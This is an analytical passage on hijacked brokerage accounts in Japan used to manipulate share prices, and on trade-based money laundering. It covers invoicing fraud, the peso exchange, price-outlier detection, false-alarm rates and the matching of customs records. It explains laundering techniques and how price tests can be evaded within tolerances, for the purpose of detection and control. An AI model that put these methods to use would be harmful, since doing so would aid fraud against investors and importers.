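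Suppose a thief sells a customer's index fund for its fair value of ¥1 million and pays ¥1 million for small-company shares worth ¥800,000. The turnover is ¥2 million, but the value leak is ¥200,000. If the thief then sells those shares and buys others, the turnover grows again, whether or not the customer loses any more.

The totals have since risen, though much more slowly. 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件* (2026), a news report on the regulator's November 13, 2026 update, gives 10,782 cases since January 2025, with sales of ¥441.9 billion and purchases of ¥386.9 billion. The ¥55 billion difference isn't the loss either, since money the thieves didn't spend could have stayed in the accounts as cash.

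| Month | Cases | Sales (¥ billion) | Purchases (¥ billion) |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| April 2025 | 3,033 | 162.5 | 142.3 |
| December 2025 | 116 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| April 2026 | 101 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| September 2026 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 139 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

An April 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal described a part-time worker who lost ¥639,777, about 12% of her holdings, when her account at Rakuten Securities was used to buy Chinese shares. Another investor said he had lost around ¥50 million. He had only ever bought funds that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but a thief used his account to buy individual shares on margin, with money borrowed from the broker. He sold the shares when their prices collapsed, and the broker said it would sell his funds to cover what he owed. His permission to trade had included permission to borrow, so the thief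 could risk more than the cash in the account.

One of the stocks he named was DesignOne Japan. On April 16, 5.8 million of its shares traded, about 30 times the daily average. The hijacked orders probably helped set that day's price, so that price would be a poor reference for judging his loss.

### Compensation and stronger logins

At first, many victims could find no one to help them. The police told the part-time worker that the victim was Rakuten, and Rakuten told her that it was not at fault. On April 22, 2025, Japan's finance minister said the government had told brokers to discuss compensation in good faith. The head of the brokers' association had already said that refusing compensation to every victim would be unacceptable. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* notes that the industry then moved towards compensating its customers, which the rules did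 not strictly require. It suggests that the brokers wanted to reassure new investors, and that some had been slow to add login checks to their apps. The regulator's monthly table does not include losses or compensation.

The authorities concentrated on keeping intruders out. One-time codes sent to customers had proved weak protection, because a fake website can ask for the code and the thief can use it on the real site within moments. The regulator, the police and the brokers' association therefore asked every online broker to offer, and eventually require, logins that resist phishing, according to 日本時事新聞. The usual choice is a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces a password. The regulator is also adding such logins to its supervisory guidelines.

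Passkeys are also vulnerable if the customer stores them online. In October 2026 the broker SMBC Nikko warned, in *パスキー等を保存している「Apple Account」や「Google アカウント」の乗っ取り被害にご注意ください* (2026), that a thief who takes over a customer's Apple or Google account might use the passkeys saved there to enter the brokerage account. The same month, cases of fraudulent trading rose from 3 to 139. The regulator has not said why, so the rise can't yet be attributed to stored passkeys.

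Better logins help, but they address only one way a bad trader can get into an account. They would not have stopped Jon Ruggles at Delta, because his employer had authorized him to trade.

### The Wilson Learning charge

The first criminal case shows the Japanese method in detail. In December 2025, Japan's Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission filed a charge against a company called L&H and the director who ran it (*Filing of a Criminal Charge Regarding Market Manipulation Case Involving Unauthorized Access*, 2025). The charge covers a single day, March 17, 2025, and concerns shares in Wilson Learning Worldwide, which trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

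According to the commission, the director and unidentified accomplices used L&H's account and hijacked accounts in ten other names to buy 1,394,300 shares at rising prices. L&H also placed low-priced orders to buy another 494,100 shares, which made the market look busier. The group also arranged matched trades in which L&H sold 527,600 shares and nine of the hijacked accounts bought them at the same moment and price. Finally, L&H sold 722,900 shares on the market at the raised price.

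Three weeks earlier, Jiji Press had reported the arrest of two people in what is evidently the same case. The date and the ten hijacked accounts match, although the agency did not name the company whose shares the suspects traded. It said the share price rose from ¥84 to ¥110 and the suspects made about ¥8.6 million.

With ¥84 as the reference price, a hijacked account that bought at the ¥110 peak overpaid by ¥26 a share. By this rough estimate, the matched trades moved at most 527,600 × ¥26, or about ¥13.7 million, from the nine accounts to L&H. The true amount was probably well below that, because the price took time to reach ¥110. If the entire ¥8.6 million came from the final sale of 722,900 shares, L&H made about ¥12 a share, less than half of the ¥26 rise.

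The thieves had to spend a lot of other people's money to make this profit. At prices between ¥84 and ¥110, buying 1,394,300 shares cost between ¥117 million and ¥153 million, so the profit was only about 6% or 7% of that. The criminals in the CyberNews report advertised 80%. Someone who bought Wilson Learning shares at the peak still owned shares worth about three quarters of their purchase price, whereas Sarin's Viacoins were worth perhaps a hundredth of theirs.

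Bystanders may have lost money here as well. The commission did not say who bought the last 722,900 shares. Some buyers may have been ordinary investors drawn in by the rising price and heavy trading, a kind of mistake that the law against market manipulation is meant to prevent. In the earlier cases, strangers mostly gained from the thieves' trades by selling at high prices or buying at low ones.

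Nobody stopped the trades on the day they were made. Brokers and the commission alerted the police in April, and the arrests came in late November, more than eight months after L&H had sold its shares.

### The limit on withdrawals and the exit of the proceeds

| | Binance, 2018 | 3Commas keys, 2022 | Japan, 2025 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| How thieves got in | Stolen passwords, then new trading keys | Stolen trading keys | Stolen passwords |
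| Who gained from the trades | 31 prepared accounts and some strangers | The thief and some strangers | The thieves and other shareholders |
| What became of the thieves' proceeds | Binance blocked the withdrawals | No reported freeze | In the charged case, L&H sold the same day |
| Who covered victims' losses | Binance, for most victims | FTX offered refunds | Many brokers, after initial refusals |

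In all three thefts, money left the victims' accounts through trades, without any direct withdrawals. The attackers in 2018 failed because Binance stopped them from withdrawing what they had gained on the other side of the trade.

The restriction on the victims' accounts still forced thieves to share their gains with other traders and to trade in ways that attracted attention. In 2018, it also forced the attackers to deposit coins of their own, which they lost.

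Blocking the proceeds was easier for Binance because the hijacked accounts and the 31 prepared ones were all on its own exchange, so it could see both sides of the trades and freeze the attackers' side. The attackers also traded so wildly that an automatic system detected them within minutes. A Japanese broker might see only a customer buying an unfamiliar stock, while the thief sold through a different broker, among many honest sellers. A 31% price rise is also much less conspicuous than a hundredfold one.

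These cases provide much less evidence about limits on the trades themselves, because no exchange in them is known to have limited the price a hijacked account could pay. The closest thing to a test was in Japan, where some brokers stopped accepting orders to buy certain stocks, Claims Journal reported in April 2025. Cases fell from about 3,000 that month to 920 in June, but brokers were also introducing stronger logins during that period, so it is unclear how much blocking those orders contributed.

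The brokers have also considered pursuing the proceeds. In August 2025 a panel of their association was planning to discuss whether members could identify the offenders' own accounts and act against them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Brokers Seek to Identify Hackers After Fraud Surges* (2025). To do what Binance did, they would have to distinguish thieves from shareholders who had profited by chance, and do so before the thieves withdrew the money.

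## How trade-based laundering moves value

Criminals also use mispriced trades to move money among themselves. Banks and customs services have looked for such trades in international commerce for at least two decades. They face much the same difficulty as the Japanese brokers, because a crooked deal can look like an honest one.

The standard definition of trade-based money laundering dates from 2006 and comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. As FATF and Egmont Group's *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020) restates it, launderers disguise the proceeds of crime by "moving value through the use of trade transactions", either to make the money look legitimate or to finance their activities. (The Egmont Group is a network of the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions.)

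The same forged invoice could help a smuggler move goods across a border or a launderer move money across it. Officials who find the forgery may charge the carrier with customs fraud without investigating where the money came from.

### Why launderers turn to trade

According to FATF, the three main ways to launder money are through banks, by carrying cash and through trade. Tighter controls on banks and cash make trade more attractive to launderers.

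In 2010, Mexico limited how many dollar banknotes its banks could accept. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, individuals can generally deposit $4,000 a month, and businesses in border or tourist areas $14,000. Drug cartels that had been taking cash home from the United States needed another way to move it, and FinCEN believes many turned to trade. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar shift in Australia after 2017, when controls on large cash deposits at machines increased. In Japan, too, thieves turned to trades after brokers made withdrawals harder.

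The evidence that criminals shifted from smuggling cash to laundering through trade is suggestive at best. US seizures of smuggled cash fell steadily from 2012 to 2018, which might mean that criminals were using trade instead, or that officers were finding less of the cash. GAO found no estimate of how much money criminals launder through trade worldwide.

Launderers can hide transfers of value in the large volume of legitimate trade. The United States received about $7.3 billion worth of imports and nearly 79,000 containers on a typical day in fiscal year 2019.

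### A $10 invoice for a $100 phone

In an example from GAO, a criminal organisation in Country A spends $10 million of illicit money on 100,000 phones worth $100 each. It exports them to an accomplice in Country B but invoices them at $10 each. The accomplice pays $1 million and sells the phones for $10 million.

The group began with $10 million in Country A and $1 million in Country B. It ended with $1 million in A and $10 million in B, so $9 million in value moved from A to B. The only international payment was the accomplice's $1 million, which went in the opposite direction.

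The formula for a sale at a bad price gives the same answer, 100,000 × ($100 − $10) = $9 million. For a principal, that loss would be a value leak, but the exporter accepts it on purpose because the gain goes to its own side.

A 90% discount is conspicuous. If the group invoiced the phones at $90 each, every shipment of 100,000 would move only $1 million. The group would need nine shipments to move the same $9 million, but each 10% discount could pass as ordinary.

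FATF and Egmont Group describe an Australian investigation, begun in 2017, into a network that used this method to move some of the proceeds of drug sales in North America. The network bought small electronic devices in Australia and exported them to South-East Asia and the Middle East at understated values. More than A$500 million had passed through Australian bank accounts since 2014, but the device exports moved only part of it, because the network also sent money abroad by bank transfer.

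Over-invoicing moves value from the buyer to the seller. If an exporter invoices 100,000 phones at $100 each when they are worth only $10, the importer pays $10 million for $1 million worth of phones, and the exporter gains $9 million. Unlike in under-invoicing, the value moves in the same direction as the payment, and the importer can use the phones to justify the payment to its bank. Over-invoicing suits people whose money is already in a bank and who need an excuse to send it abroad. Under-invoicing is more useful to a group with a lot of cash, which it can first use to buy goods.

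### Which recorded fact is false

A false price is only one way to do this. If a buyer pays P in total and receives q units that are really worth v each, the value moved to the seller is

P − qv.

A negative result means value has moved to the buyer. Launderers need a gap between P and qv and paperwork that hides it. They can create the gap by lying about the price or about what the buyer received.

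| Technique | Example | False record | Value moved |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Under-invoicing | 100,000 phones worth $100 each, invoiced at $10 | Price | $9 million to the buyer |
| Over-shipping | 100,000 phones shipped, 50,000 invoiced at $100 | Quantity | $5 million to the buyer |
| False type | The same phones, declared as USB drives at $10 each | Type of goods | $9 million to the buyer |
| False quality | 100,000 worn-out phones worth $10 each, sold as new at $100 | Quality of goods | $9 million to the seller |
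| Multiple invoicing | One honest $10 million shipment, paid for twice | That the second payment is for something new | $10 million to the seller |
| Phantom shipment | A $10 million invoice and no phones | That the goods exist | $10 million to the seller |

Under-invoicing is the only one of these methods that necessarily puts an unusual price on the paperwork. An official who looks up the price of a USB drive may find that $10 is normal, so someone has to open the boxes to discover the phones.

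One Colombian cartel combined a false description with repeated payments. According to GAO, its representatives in the United States deposited drug money in banks and used it to buy gold from Colombia. They melted the gold down, recast it as cheap items such as nuts and bolts, and enamelled it. They then exported it to Colombia, where the cartel melted it down and sold it to them again. Each payment was for real gold, possibly at a fair price, but the papers for the return shipment misdescribed the goods.

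The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a recent indictment of three people who received packages of metal widgets shipped to the United States by a Colombian company. Half of the packages allegedly contained gold cylinders, inserted into the widgets and painted over. The three are accused of selling the gold through two American companies and wiring the money to Colombia.

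With multiple invoicing, launderers can take the same documents to several banks, so that each bank sees only one payment. They also combine techniques. For example, a network may send one real shipment to see what customs officers check, then reuse its papers for shipments that never happen.

### The Black Market Peso Exchange

Money can also move through trade in which the price, quantity and description are all true. The best-known method is the Black Market Peso Exchange, which Latin American drug cartels have used to bring home their earnings from the United States.

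Suppose a gang has $1 million in cash in the United States and wants pesos in Colombia. A Colombian importer has pesos and wants to buy $1 million worth of American refrigerators, but currency restrictions make dollars hard to get. A currency broker can serve both. At 4,000 pesos to the dollar, the exchange works like this:

1. The gang gives $1 million to the broker's representative in the United States.
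2. The broker uses it to pay the American exporter on the importer's behalf, sometimes after depositing it in small amounts in several bank accounts.
3. The exporter ships the refrigerators to Colombia.
4. The importer sells them and pays the broker 4 billion pesos.
5. The broker keeps a commission and gives the rest of the pesos to the gang in Colombia.

The gang's dollars stayed in the United States and the importer's pesos stayed in Colombia. The exporter received $1 million for refrigerators worth $1 million, so P − qv is zero. The irregularity is that a stranger paid the importer's bill, which even a perfect price check would not detect. GAO notes that estimates of laundering based on abnormal prices probably leave these exchanges out.

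The exporter may or may not know about the gang. GAO says that merchants take part "wittingly or not", whereas FATF and Egmont Group think the importer and exporter both have some knowledge of such schemes. Some exporters do know. Two owners of a textile company in Los Angeles pleaded guilty after receiving about $370,000 in four cash deliveries for goods they had shipped to Latin America.

In a New Zealand case, fruit exporters received about $1.5 million over 18 months from the Eastern European bank accounts of shell companies, which are companies with no real business of their own. The fruit was real and went to South-East Asia. The exporters' representatives could not explain to investigators why unrelated companies were paying for it. The banks had received invoices, signed by a manager who did not exist, for ceramic tiles supposedly sold to a company in Eastern Europe.

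Launderers can also change who receives the money. A network that French, Belgian and Dutch police investigated from 2016 bought potatoes and onions in the Netherlands and Germany and exported them to North Africa. The buyers had to pay their invoices into accounts that drug traffickers controlled. Investigators suspected the network of laundering about €400 million in an estimated four years. They discovered the network because a routine vehicle check turned up €300,000.

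Chinese networks now dominate professional money laundering for drug cartels, according to the U.S. Treasury, and they use a more elaborate version of the peso exchange. China lets each citizen convert only about $50,000 worth of its currency, the renminbi, per year, so many will pay well for dollars. As FinCEN explains, a network collects a cartel's dollars in the United States while its partners in Mexico pay the cartel in pesos. The network then sells the dollars to Chinese customers, who pay in renminbi inside China. Finally, it sells the renminbi for pesos to importers in Mexico who need to pay Chinese suppliers, and it can use those pesos to pay the next cartel.

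Goods are traded only at the last step, and the importers may be paying fair prices. The people on either side of these exchanges often do not know the other side exists. From 2020 to 2024, financial institutions reported $312 billion in suspicious activity that they associated with such networks. That figure includes suspected rather than confirmed laundering, and it covers all the networks' methods, not only trade.

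### What a bank sees when it handles only the payment

About 80% of international trade is on open account, according to the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks. This means the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later, usually within 30 to 90 days. The buyer's bank sends the money but typically receives no documents about the goods.

In GAO's phone example, the bank would see one electronics company pay another $1 million. It would not know whether the money was for 100,000 phones, 10,000 phones or none. In the formula, the bank would know P but not q or v.

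Some forms of payment give banks more documents to examine. In a documentary collection, the seller's bank forwards shipping papers to the buyer's bank, which then pays, but the banks do not necessarily verify the papers. Without access to customs records, a bank cannot promptly confirm that a shipment took place. The description of the goods may also be too vague for the bank to estimate a fair price, and some goods have no public market price. The New Zealand banks also had invoices, but these described the wrong goods and named a buyer in the wrong part of the world.

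Customs officers can open a container and count the phones, but they have time to examine only a small fraction of shipments and do not see who pays. A freight company has the transport documents, and the exporter knows that a stranger has paid the bill. Each could honestly report that nothing looked wrong. Investigators try to match one country's customs records with another's because the information is scattered, which FATF and the Egmont Group consider a central obstacle.

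Banks' reports suggest that they detect little trade-based laundering. From 2014 to 2018, financial institutions sent FinCEN about 9.6 million suspicious activity reports and marked 7,044 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as trade-based laundering. They may have filed other cases under different headings, but FinCEN officials acknowledged that institutions often lack the information to recognise such a scheme.

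Banning open-account trade would be impractical because most honest trade depends on it. More paperwork would help, but a checker who sees only documents can confirm only that they agree with one another, which launderers can arrange. To calculate P − qv, someone has to compare the payment with the goods themselves.

A Japanese broker has a similarly partial view if it holds the hijacked account and the thief sells through another broker.

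### How far the comparison with an agent holds

A seller normally won't sell a $100 phone for $10, because the seller would bear the loss. Laundering and theft both remove this safeguard. A launderer accepts the low price because an accomplice gains what the exporter loses. A thief who controls a principal's agent accepts it too, because the principal bears the loss.

GAO points out that in laundering with false papers, the buyer and seller normally both know that the papers are false, whereas in fraud one side deceives the other. Nobody in a laundering deal is likely to complain, so investigators may depend on luck, such as finding cash in a car. A robbed principal, however, has not agreed to the transfer and has reason to complain, as some of Binance's customers did within hours of the Viacoin attack. Small losses may still go unreported because the principal doesn't notice them.

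The principal also has better records than a customs officer, who starts with papers that two conspirators may have prepared to match. A company can look up what it paid and count what arrived. This advantage shrinks if the agent keeps those records. An agent that buys 5,000 parts from an accomplice could record a full delivery when only 3,000 came, so somebody else should count the parts.

Most usefully, the principal can set rules in advance. A government cannot easily forbid every strange price, because honest companies clear out old stock and give large discounts. To convict a launderer, prosecutors must also prove that the money came from crime and that the defendant knew it, but a principal can refuse a trade just because it looks bad, without proving anything about the other side.

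Thieves can work much faster than launderers. A laundering network wants a route that will keep working, so investigators may have years to find a pattern. They could expose a purchasing agent that favours one supplier month after month in the same way. But the Binance attackers placed all their trades within two minutes, and a pattern found afterwards can only help with recovery.

Governments can investigate a counterparty more easily than a principal can. They can demand bank records and ask other countries for help, even if the answers are slow. A principal who trades on an exchange may know nothing about the counterparty. Delta had records of its own trades, but a company has no general right to inspect the brokerage account of an employee's wife.

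The arithmetic of trade-based laundering also applies to an agent that buys goods. A normal price is reassuring only if the right quantity arrives and the goods match the invoice's description. These checks are less of a concern on an exchange, which records the quantity and transfers the asset, so the price and the counterparty matter most there.

The peso exchange is a less exact parallel, since everyone in it can receive fair value, but it shows that a principal should check who gets paid. Suppose an agent orders 5,000 parts at a fair price of $10 each and all of them arrive, but the agent sends the $50,000 to an accomplice's bank account. The price and delivery are correct, but the principal still owes the supplier $50,000.

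An agent that sells goods should also check who is paying. If it accepts money from strangers, it may make the principal part of someone else's peso exchange. The principal receives the full price and loses no value, but may later have to explain to the police why a drug gang paid for the goods.

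## Finding mispriced trades

The usual way to find a mispriced trade is to compare the prices of similar goods and look for outliers. Investigators of trade-based money laundering have used versions of this test for more than twenty years. A company can run the same test on the prices its purchasing agent pays.

### The unit-price test

The test has four steps:

1. Group similar goods together, usually by the product codes that customs services around the world share.
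2. Divide the value of each shipment by its weight, or by the number of items, to get a unit price.
3. Choose a normal range of unit prices for each group.
4. Flag every shipment outside the range.

The third step is the hardest to get right. A popular choice is the interquartile range, which runs from the price that a quarter of shipments fall below (the first quartile) to the price that a quarter exceed (the third quartile).

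Suppose customs officers have eight invoices for similar phones, at $10, $90, $94, $98, $100, $104, $110 and $150 each. The first quartile is $92 and the third is $107, so the test flags the phones at $10, $90, $110 and $150. The $10 invoice could be the one from GAO's laundering example. The $150 phones may be a better model, and the $90 and $110 prices are not unusual.

The test flagged half the invoices because the interquartile range contains only the middle half of any set of prices. It would flag about half of all trades no matter how many of the traders were honest.

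The finance scholar John Zdanowicz is closely associated with this method. *Money laundering and income tax evasion* (2005), which he wrote with de Boyrie and Pak, used the interquartile range to define abnormal prices in trade between the United States and any other country. They proposed using it to choose which cargo to audit or inspect. This is sensible because inspectors who can open only ten containers can start with the shipments furthest outside the range and ignore the $90 phones.

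It is riskier to add up the flagged amounts and call the total misinvoicing. UNCTAD (2021), the United Nations' trade and development body, teaches a method that counts only the part of a price outside the range. If Q is the quantity, P the unit price, and L and U the lower and upper limits, then

undervalued amount = Q × max(0, L − P)

overvalued amount = Q × max(0, P − U).

If 100,000 phones are invoiced at $10 each and the lower price limit is $92, the formula gives an undervalued amount of $8.2 million. If the phones are really worth $100 each, the true amount is $9 million. But the formula also counts $43 as mispriced for every phone honestly priced at $150.

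These errors can be large in total. Suppose every trader is honest and prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average price. With limits at the quartiles, the formula would still count about 3% of all trade as mispriced, or $3 billion of every $100 billion. UNCTAD also offers a range that experts set around a central price to allow for factors such as volatile markets, contract terms and transport costs. This range doesn't necessarily flag half of all trades, but the result depends on the experts' judgement.

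Another remedy is to widen the range. John Tukey's standard rule puts the limits, called fences, 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile and above the third. In the phone example, the interquartile range is $15, so the fences are at $69.50 and $129.50, and only the $10 and $150 phones fall outside. If prices follow a bell curve, the fences flag about 0.7% of them.

Discarding half the data is less of a problem for someone who only wants a reference price. DIA's *IR*, the documentation for a service that publishes cryptocurrency prices, describes a filter that drops trades in the top and bottom quartiles before the service calculates an average. An honest trader loses nothing when DIA ignores a trade, whereas an honest importer may wait days for customs to search a container. (The filter helps less if false trades make up much of the market.)

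### Results from outlier detectors

*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applied a quartile-based test to 100,000 records from 2020 to 2022 and flagged 1,351 of them, about 1.4%, for unusual prices per kilogram. Limits set at the quartiles would have flagged about half the records, so the test's limits must have been well outside them.

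Bin Ramli set aside 63 of these records because the goods weighed less than a kilogram. A small error in a tiny weight can produce an absurd price per kilogram, so these were more likely to be bad data than crime. The other 1,288 went into a queue for customs officers to review. The route from Thailand to Hong Kong appeared repeatedly. Most of its flagged prices were below about $300 a kilogram, but one exceeded $4,000.

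The records came from UN Comtrade, a United Nations database that generally gives totals for a product traded between two countries over a period, not individual shipments. These totals can hide a manipulated price among normal ones. If nine of ten equal-weight shipments cost $10 a kilogram and the other costs $30, the average is $12, so a price three times the normal one appears only 20% too high.

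Bin Ramli also gave records risk scores and trained a model to predict them. The model relied most on high values and vague descriptions such as "mixtures". Bin Ramli took this as confirmation that these are signs of illicit trade, but Bin Ramli had designed the scores, so the model could only reproduce the assumptions behind them. A jump in very large trades in early 2021 is slightly better evidence. It coincided with a new American law, the AIM Act, which restricts certain refrigerants, but honest importers also stock up before a restriction.

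*Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025), also by Bin Ramli, used a machine-learning method called an isolation forest. The method repeatedly picks a random feature of the data, such as price, and splits the records at a random value. Unusual records end up alone after far fewer splits than ordinary ones. The method can consider several features at once, and nobody has to define a normal price in advance.

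The program found a cluster of aluminium trades with a median price of $167.59 a kilogram, about 20 times the global median of $8.23. Elsewhere the paper gives the global median as $9.16, for a ratio of about 18. Bin Ramli concluded that these prices pointed to systematic laundering through over-invoicing.

That conclusion is much too strong, because the comparison doesn't group similar goods, which is the first step of the unit-price test. The data covered 31 product codes, from bauxite ore to household articles, so the global median is a poor reference price for any one of them. More than a fifth of the anomalies were in a mixed category that includes nails, screws and bolts. A precision aircraft part can easily cost 20 times as much per kilogram as plain metal.

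The paper's other explanation is that exporters disguise scrap as hardware to avoid a 10% export duty in Malaysia. This might explain a false description, but not the price. Someone passing off scrap as screws would want it to look like ordinary screws, and declaring an extraordinary price would attract attention.

Some detectors don't use prices. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (Datta, Muthiah and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used American import records from 2015 to 2017 to learn which combinations of weight, quantity, carrier, port, product and country were normal, by comparing real records with artificial ones. The model could flag timber arriving by an unusual route, but it could not detect that a buyer had paid ten times too much, because the selected data did not include the price.

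Datta and colleagues also tested the model on public datasets with known anomalies, where it compared well with other methods. But they had no list of timber shipments known to be illegal, and Bin Ramli had no confirmed cases for either study. All three detectors can flag unusual records, but none of these studies shows how often an unusual record is a crime.

### Why an unusual price is not proof

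Goods with the same product code can differ in quality, age and brand, and honest companies sometimes give large discounts. Someone may also have entered the weight in grams instead of kilograms, which makes the price per kilogram look a thousand times too low.

An abnormal price may also be a sign of a crime other than a hidden transfer of value. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes importers who bring plastic waste into Malaysia but declare it as new plastic, which is taxed at 8% to 11% instead of 34%. On a $100,000 shipment, this saves at least $23,000. The importers declare the low price they really paid, so the shipment looks far too cheap for new plastic. A price test would correctly flag it, but the importer has lied about the goods to evade tax, and no value has secretly moved between buyer and seller.

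To measure how often a price test is right, researchers would need to follow up the shipments it flags and count how many were illicit. The confirmed cases that governments publish rarely make this possible. In July 2026, a US task force on trade fraud announced more than $1 billion in recoveries and alleged losses, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump task force uncovers more than $1B in alleged trade fraud* (2026). Only $150 million of that came from pending cases, so most of the total is more than an allegation. But the total combines money from many kinds of case, so researchers can't use it to calculate the share of flagged shipments that were illicit.

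The U.S. Treasury's 2026 risk assessment draws mainly on Justice Department announcements, court documents, and talks with police and regulated companies. These sources show how launderers work, but cover only those who were caught. If investigators found most of them through informants or vehicle checks, their cases are little evidence of how well a price test would have worked.

### Why most flags are false alarms

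A test can be fairly accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose 1 trade in 1,000 is illicit, and a test catches 80% of illicit trades and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 trades:

| | Illicit | Honest | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags are correct, or about 1.6%. An investigator would have to check roughly 63 flagged trades to find each illicit one, compared with 1,000 trades if they were picked at random.

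The quartile filter does much worse. Even if it caught every illicit trade, it would also flag about 50,000 honest ones, and only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a test that catches 80% of illicit trades could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,250 honest ones.

Nobody knows whether the true rate of illicit trades is 1 in 1,000. About 14% of the flags would be correct if the rate were 1 in 100, and about 0.16% if it were 1 in 10,000.

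Inspectors can improve these odds by adding a second test, such as whether the exporter is a newly formed company. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, 64 illicit trades and about 250 honest ones would fail both. About 20% of the trades flagged by both tests would be illicit, but inspectors would miss 36 of the 100 illicit trades. In practice, the errors are probably related. For example, a firm that sells rare machine parts may have strange prices, few customers and unusual routes for the same innocent reason.

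False alarms are also less of a burden when screening an agent's trades than when screening cargo. If US customs flagged 5% of the nearly 79,000 containers that arrive on a typical day, it would have to search almost 4,000. A principal who refuses 5% of an agent's honest trades would only lose some good deals.

### What a price test cannot see

Traders can also avoid a flag by staying inside the range. Suppose a test accepts any price within a fraction t of the reference price. Someone who buys q units with a reference price of v can pay up to v(1 + t) for each. The most the buyer can overpay without a flag is

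q × [v(1 + t) − v] = tqv.

A test that compares prices with a reference price can miss losses up to the tolerated deviation times the value of the goods at the reference price. If an agent buys parts worth $50 million at the reference price in a year and the test tolerates a 10% deviation, the agent can overpay by $5 million without being flagged, regardless of how many orders it places.

The formula gives a maximum, which an agent reaches only by overpaying the full 10% every time. It also assumes the reference price is right. If the reference price is 5% too high, the agent can overpay by 15.5% of the true value.

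A smaller tolerance lets launderers move less value undetected but causes more false alarms. In the phone example, the lowest price that Tukey's fences accept is $69.50. A launderer could therefore invoice 100,000 phones worth $100 each at $69.50 and move $3.05 million without a flag. With limits at the quartiles, the lowest accepted price is $92 and the launderer could move only $800,000, but officers would have to investigate half of all shipments.

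Averaging many trades can reveal mispricing that checks on individual trades miss. An honest buyer should pay slightly above the reference price on some orders and slightly below it on others. Suppose honest prices typically differ from the reference price by about 5% either way. Over 100 unrelated orders of similar size, the average difference should usually be within 1%. An agent that overpays by 8% every time would pass a 10% limit on each order, but its average difference would be 8%, far outside that range.

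A cheating agent could bring the average down by buying other parts below the reference price, but this would return some of the money to the principal. Averages are therefore a good check on an agent that makes many purchases, but they are less useful if the agent makes only two large ones or if the reference price is slightly wrong in the same direction every time.

### Matching both countries' records

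Most international shipments leave two official records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country. If Colombia records $10 million worth of phones leaving for the United States and the United States records $1 million worth arriving, someone has probably made a mistake or lied. Investigators can find this gap without knowing what a phone should cost.

Matching the two countries' records exposes mispricing only if the records disagree. In GAO's phone example, the launderers invoice $100 phones at $10 each. If they show this invoice to customs in both countries, each country records $1 million and the records match. The unit-price test could still catch this trade. Matching is more useful when traders give the two countries different figures, perhaps because one taxes exports and the other taxes imports.

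Analysts also have to guess which export record matches which import record, because countries have no common number for each transaction. US and partner-country officials told GAO that this had made it difficult to connect the two sides of a trade.

Some researchers skip the individual trades and compare national totals, treating the gap as an estimate of misinvoicing. The main objection is that the totals would differ even if everyone were honest:

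- **Freight.** Most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Suppose an exporting country records $100 million, and the importing country records $107 million because transport cost $7 million. An analyst who assumes that transport adds 10% would expect $110 million and report $3 million as missing.
- **Timing.** Goods worth $5 million leave in December and arrive in January. The first year's records show $5 million missing, and the next year's show $5 million too much. An analyst who adds up the size of every gap would report $10 million.
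- **Classification.** Customs officers in one country record a shipment as aluminium screws, and officers in the other record it as machine parts. This creates a gap in both categories.
- **Transit.** Goods often pass through a large port on their way to another country. One country may record the port as the destination, while the final buyer's country records where the goods came from. Statisticians call this the Rotterdam effect.

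Analysts could let gaps in opposite directions cancel out, which would remove the error in the December example. But this would also hide real crimes when, for example, one company over-invoices and another under-invoices.

Defenders of the method reply that innocent errors don't explain the pattern of the gaps. The aluminium paper cites a 2004 study by the economists Fisman and Wei, which found that the gaps tend to be larger where taxes are higher. Shipping delays and clerical errors should not produce that pattern. The finding is persuasive evidence that some traders lie on purpose, but they are probably doing it to evade tax rather than to launder drug money.

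The aluminium paper goes further and treats missing information as a sign of guilt. It found that high-priced exports from countries including Britain and Norway had an "unspecified" destination, and concluded that exporters were hiding where the goods went. Some may have been, but statistical offices also withhold destinations to protect companies' commercial secrets.

Matching is therefore better at finding shipments to investigate than at measuring laundering across a country. An investigator can ask for the shipping papers to rule out an innocent cause for a single gap, but no one can do this for every gap in a national total.

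### The Trade Transparency Units

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs the main American programme for matching records. It has helped other countries set up Trade Transparency Units, which exchange customs records with the United States and look for discrepancies. Colombia set up the first in 2005. ICE calls exchanging and analysing trade data one of the most effective ways to find trade-based laundering.

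When GAO audited the programme in 2020, ICE had agreements with 17 countries, but two were not sharing data. The Philippines was renegotiating its agreement, and New Zealand had only just signed. Twelve of the 17 countries were in Latin America, and ICE had no agreement with China. Most partners sent data monthly, but Britain sent it only once a year, so a suspicious shipment might go unnoticed for many months.

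The auditors found many practical problems. Australia signed its agreement in 2012 but did not have a fully working unit until 2017. The United States and Argentina stopped sharing data from 2011 to 2015 because American officials worried about corruption in Argentina's government. Brazil's unit had to buy trade data from another Brazilian agency. Britain's data once took several months to upload because it was in the wrong format.

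ICE wanted to break up laundering networks, but its partner units often cared more about unpaid customs duties. Once they had found the missing duty, they might not investigate the criminals behind it. Most of the units were inside customs agencies that could not make arrests, so they depended on police forces that did not always cooperate.

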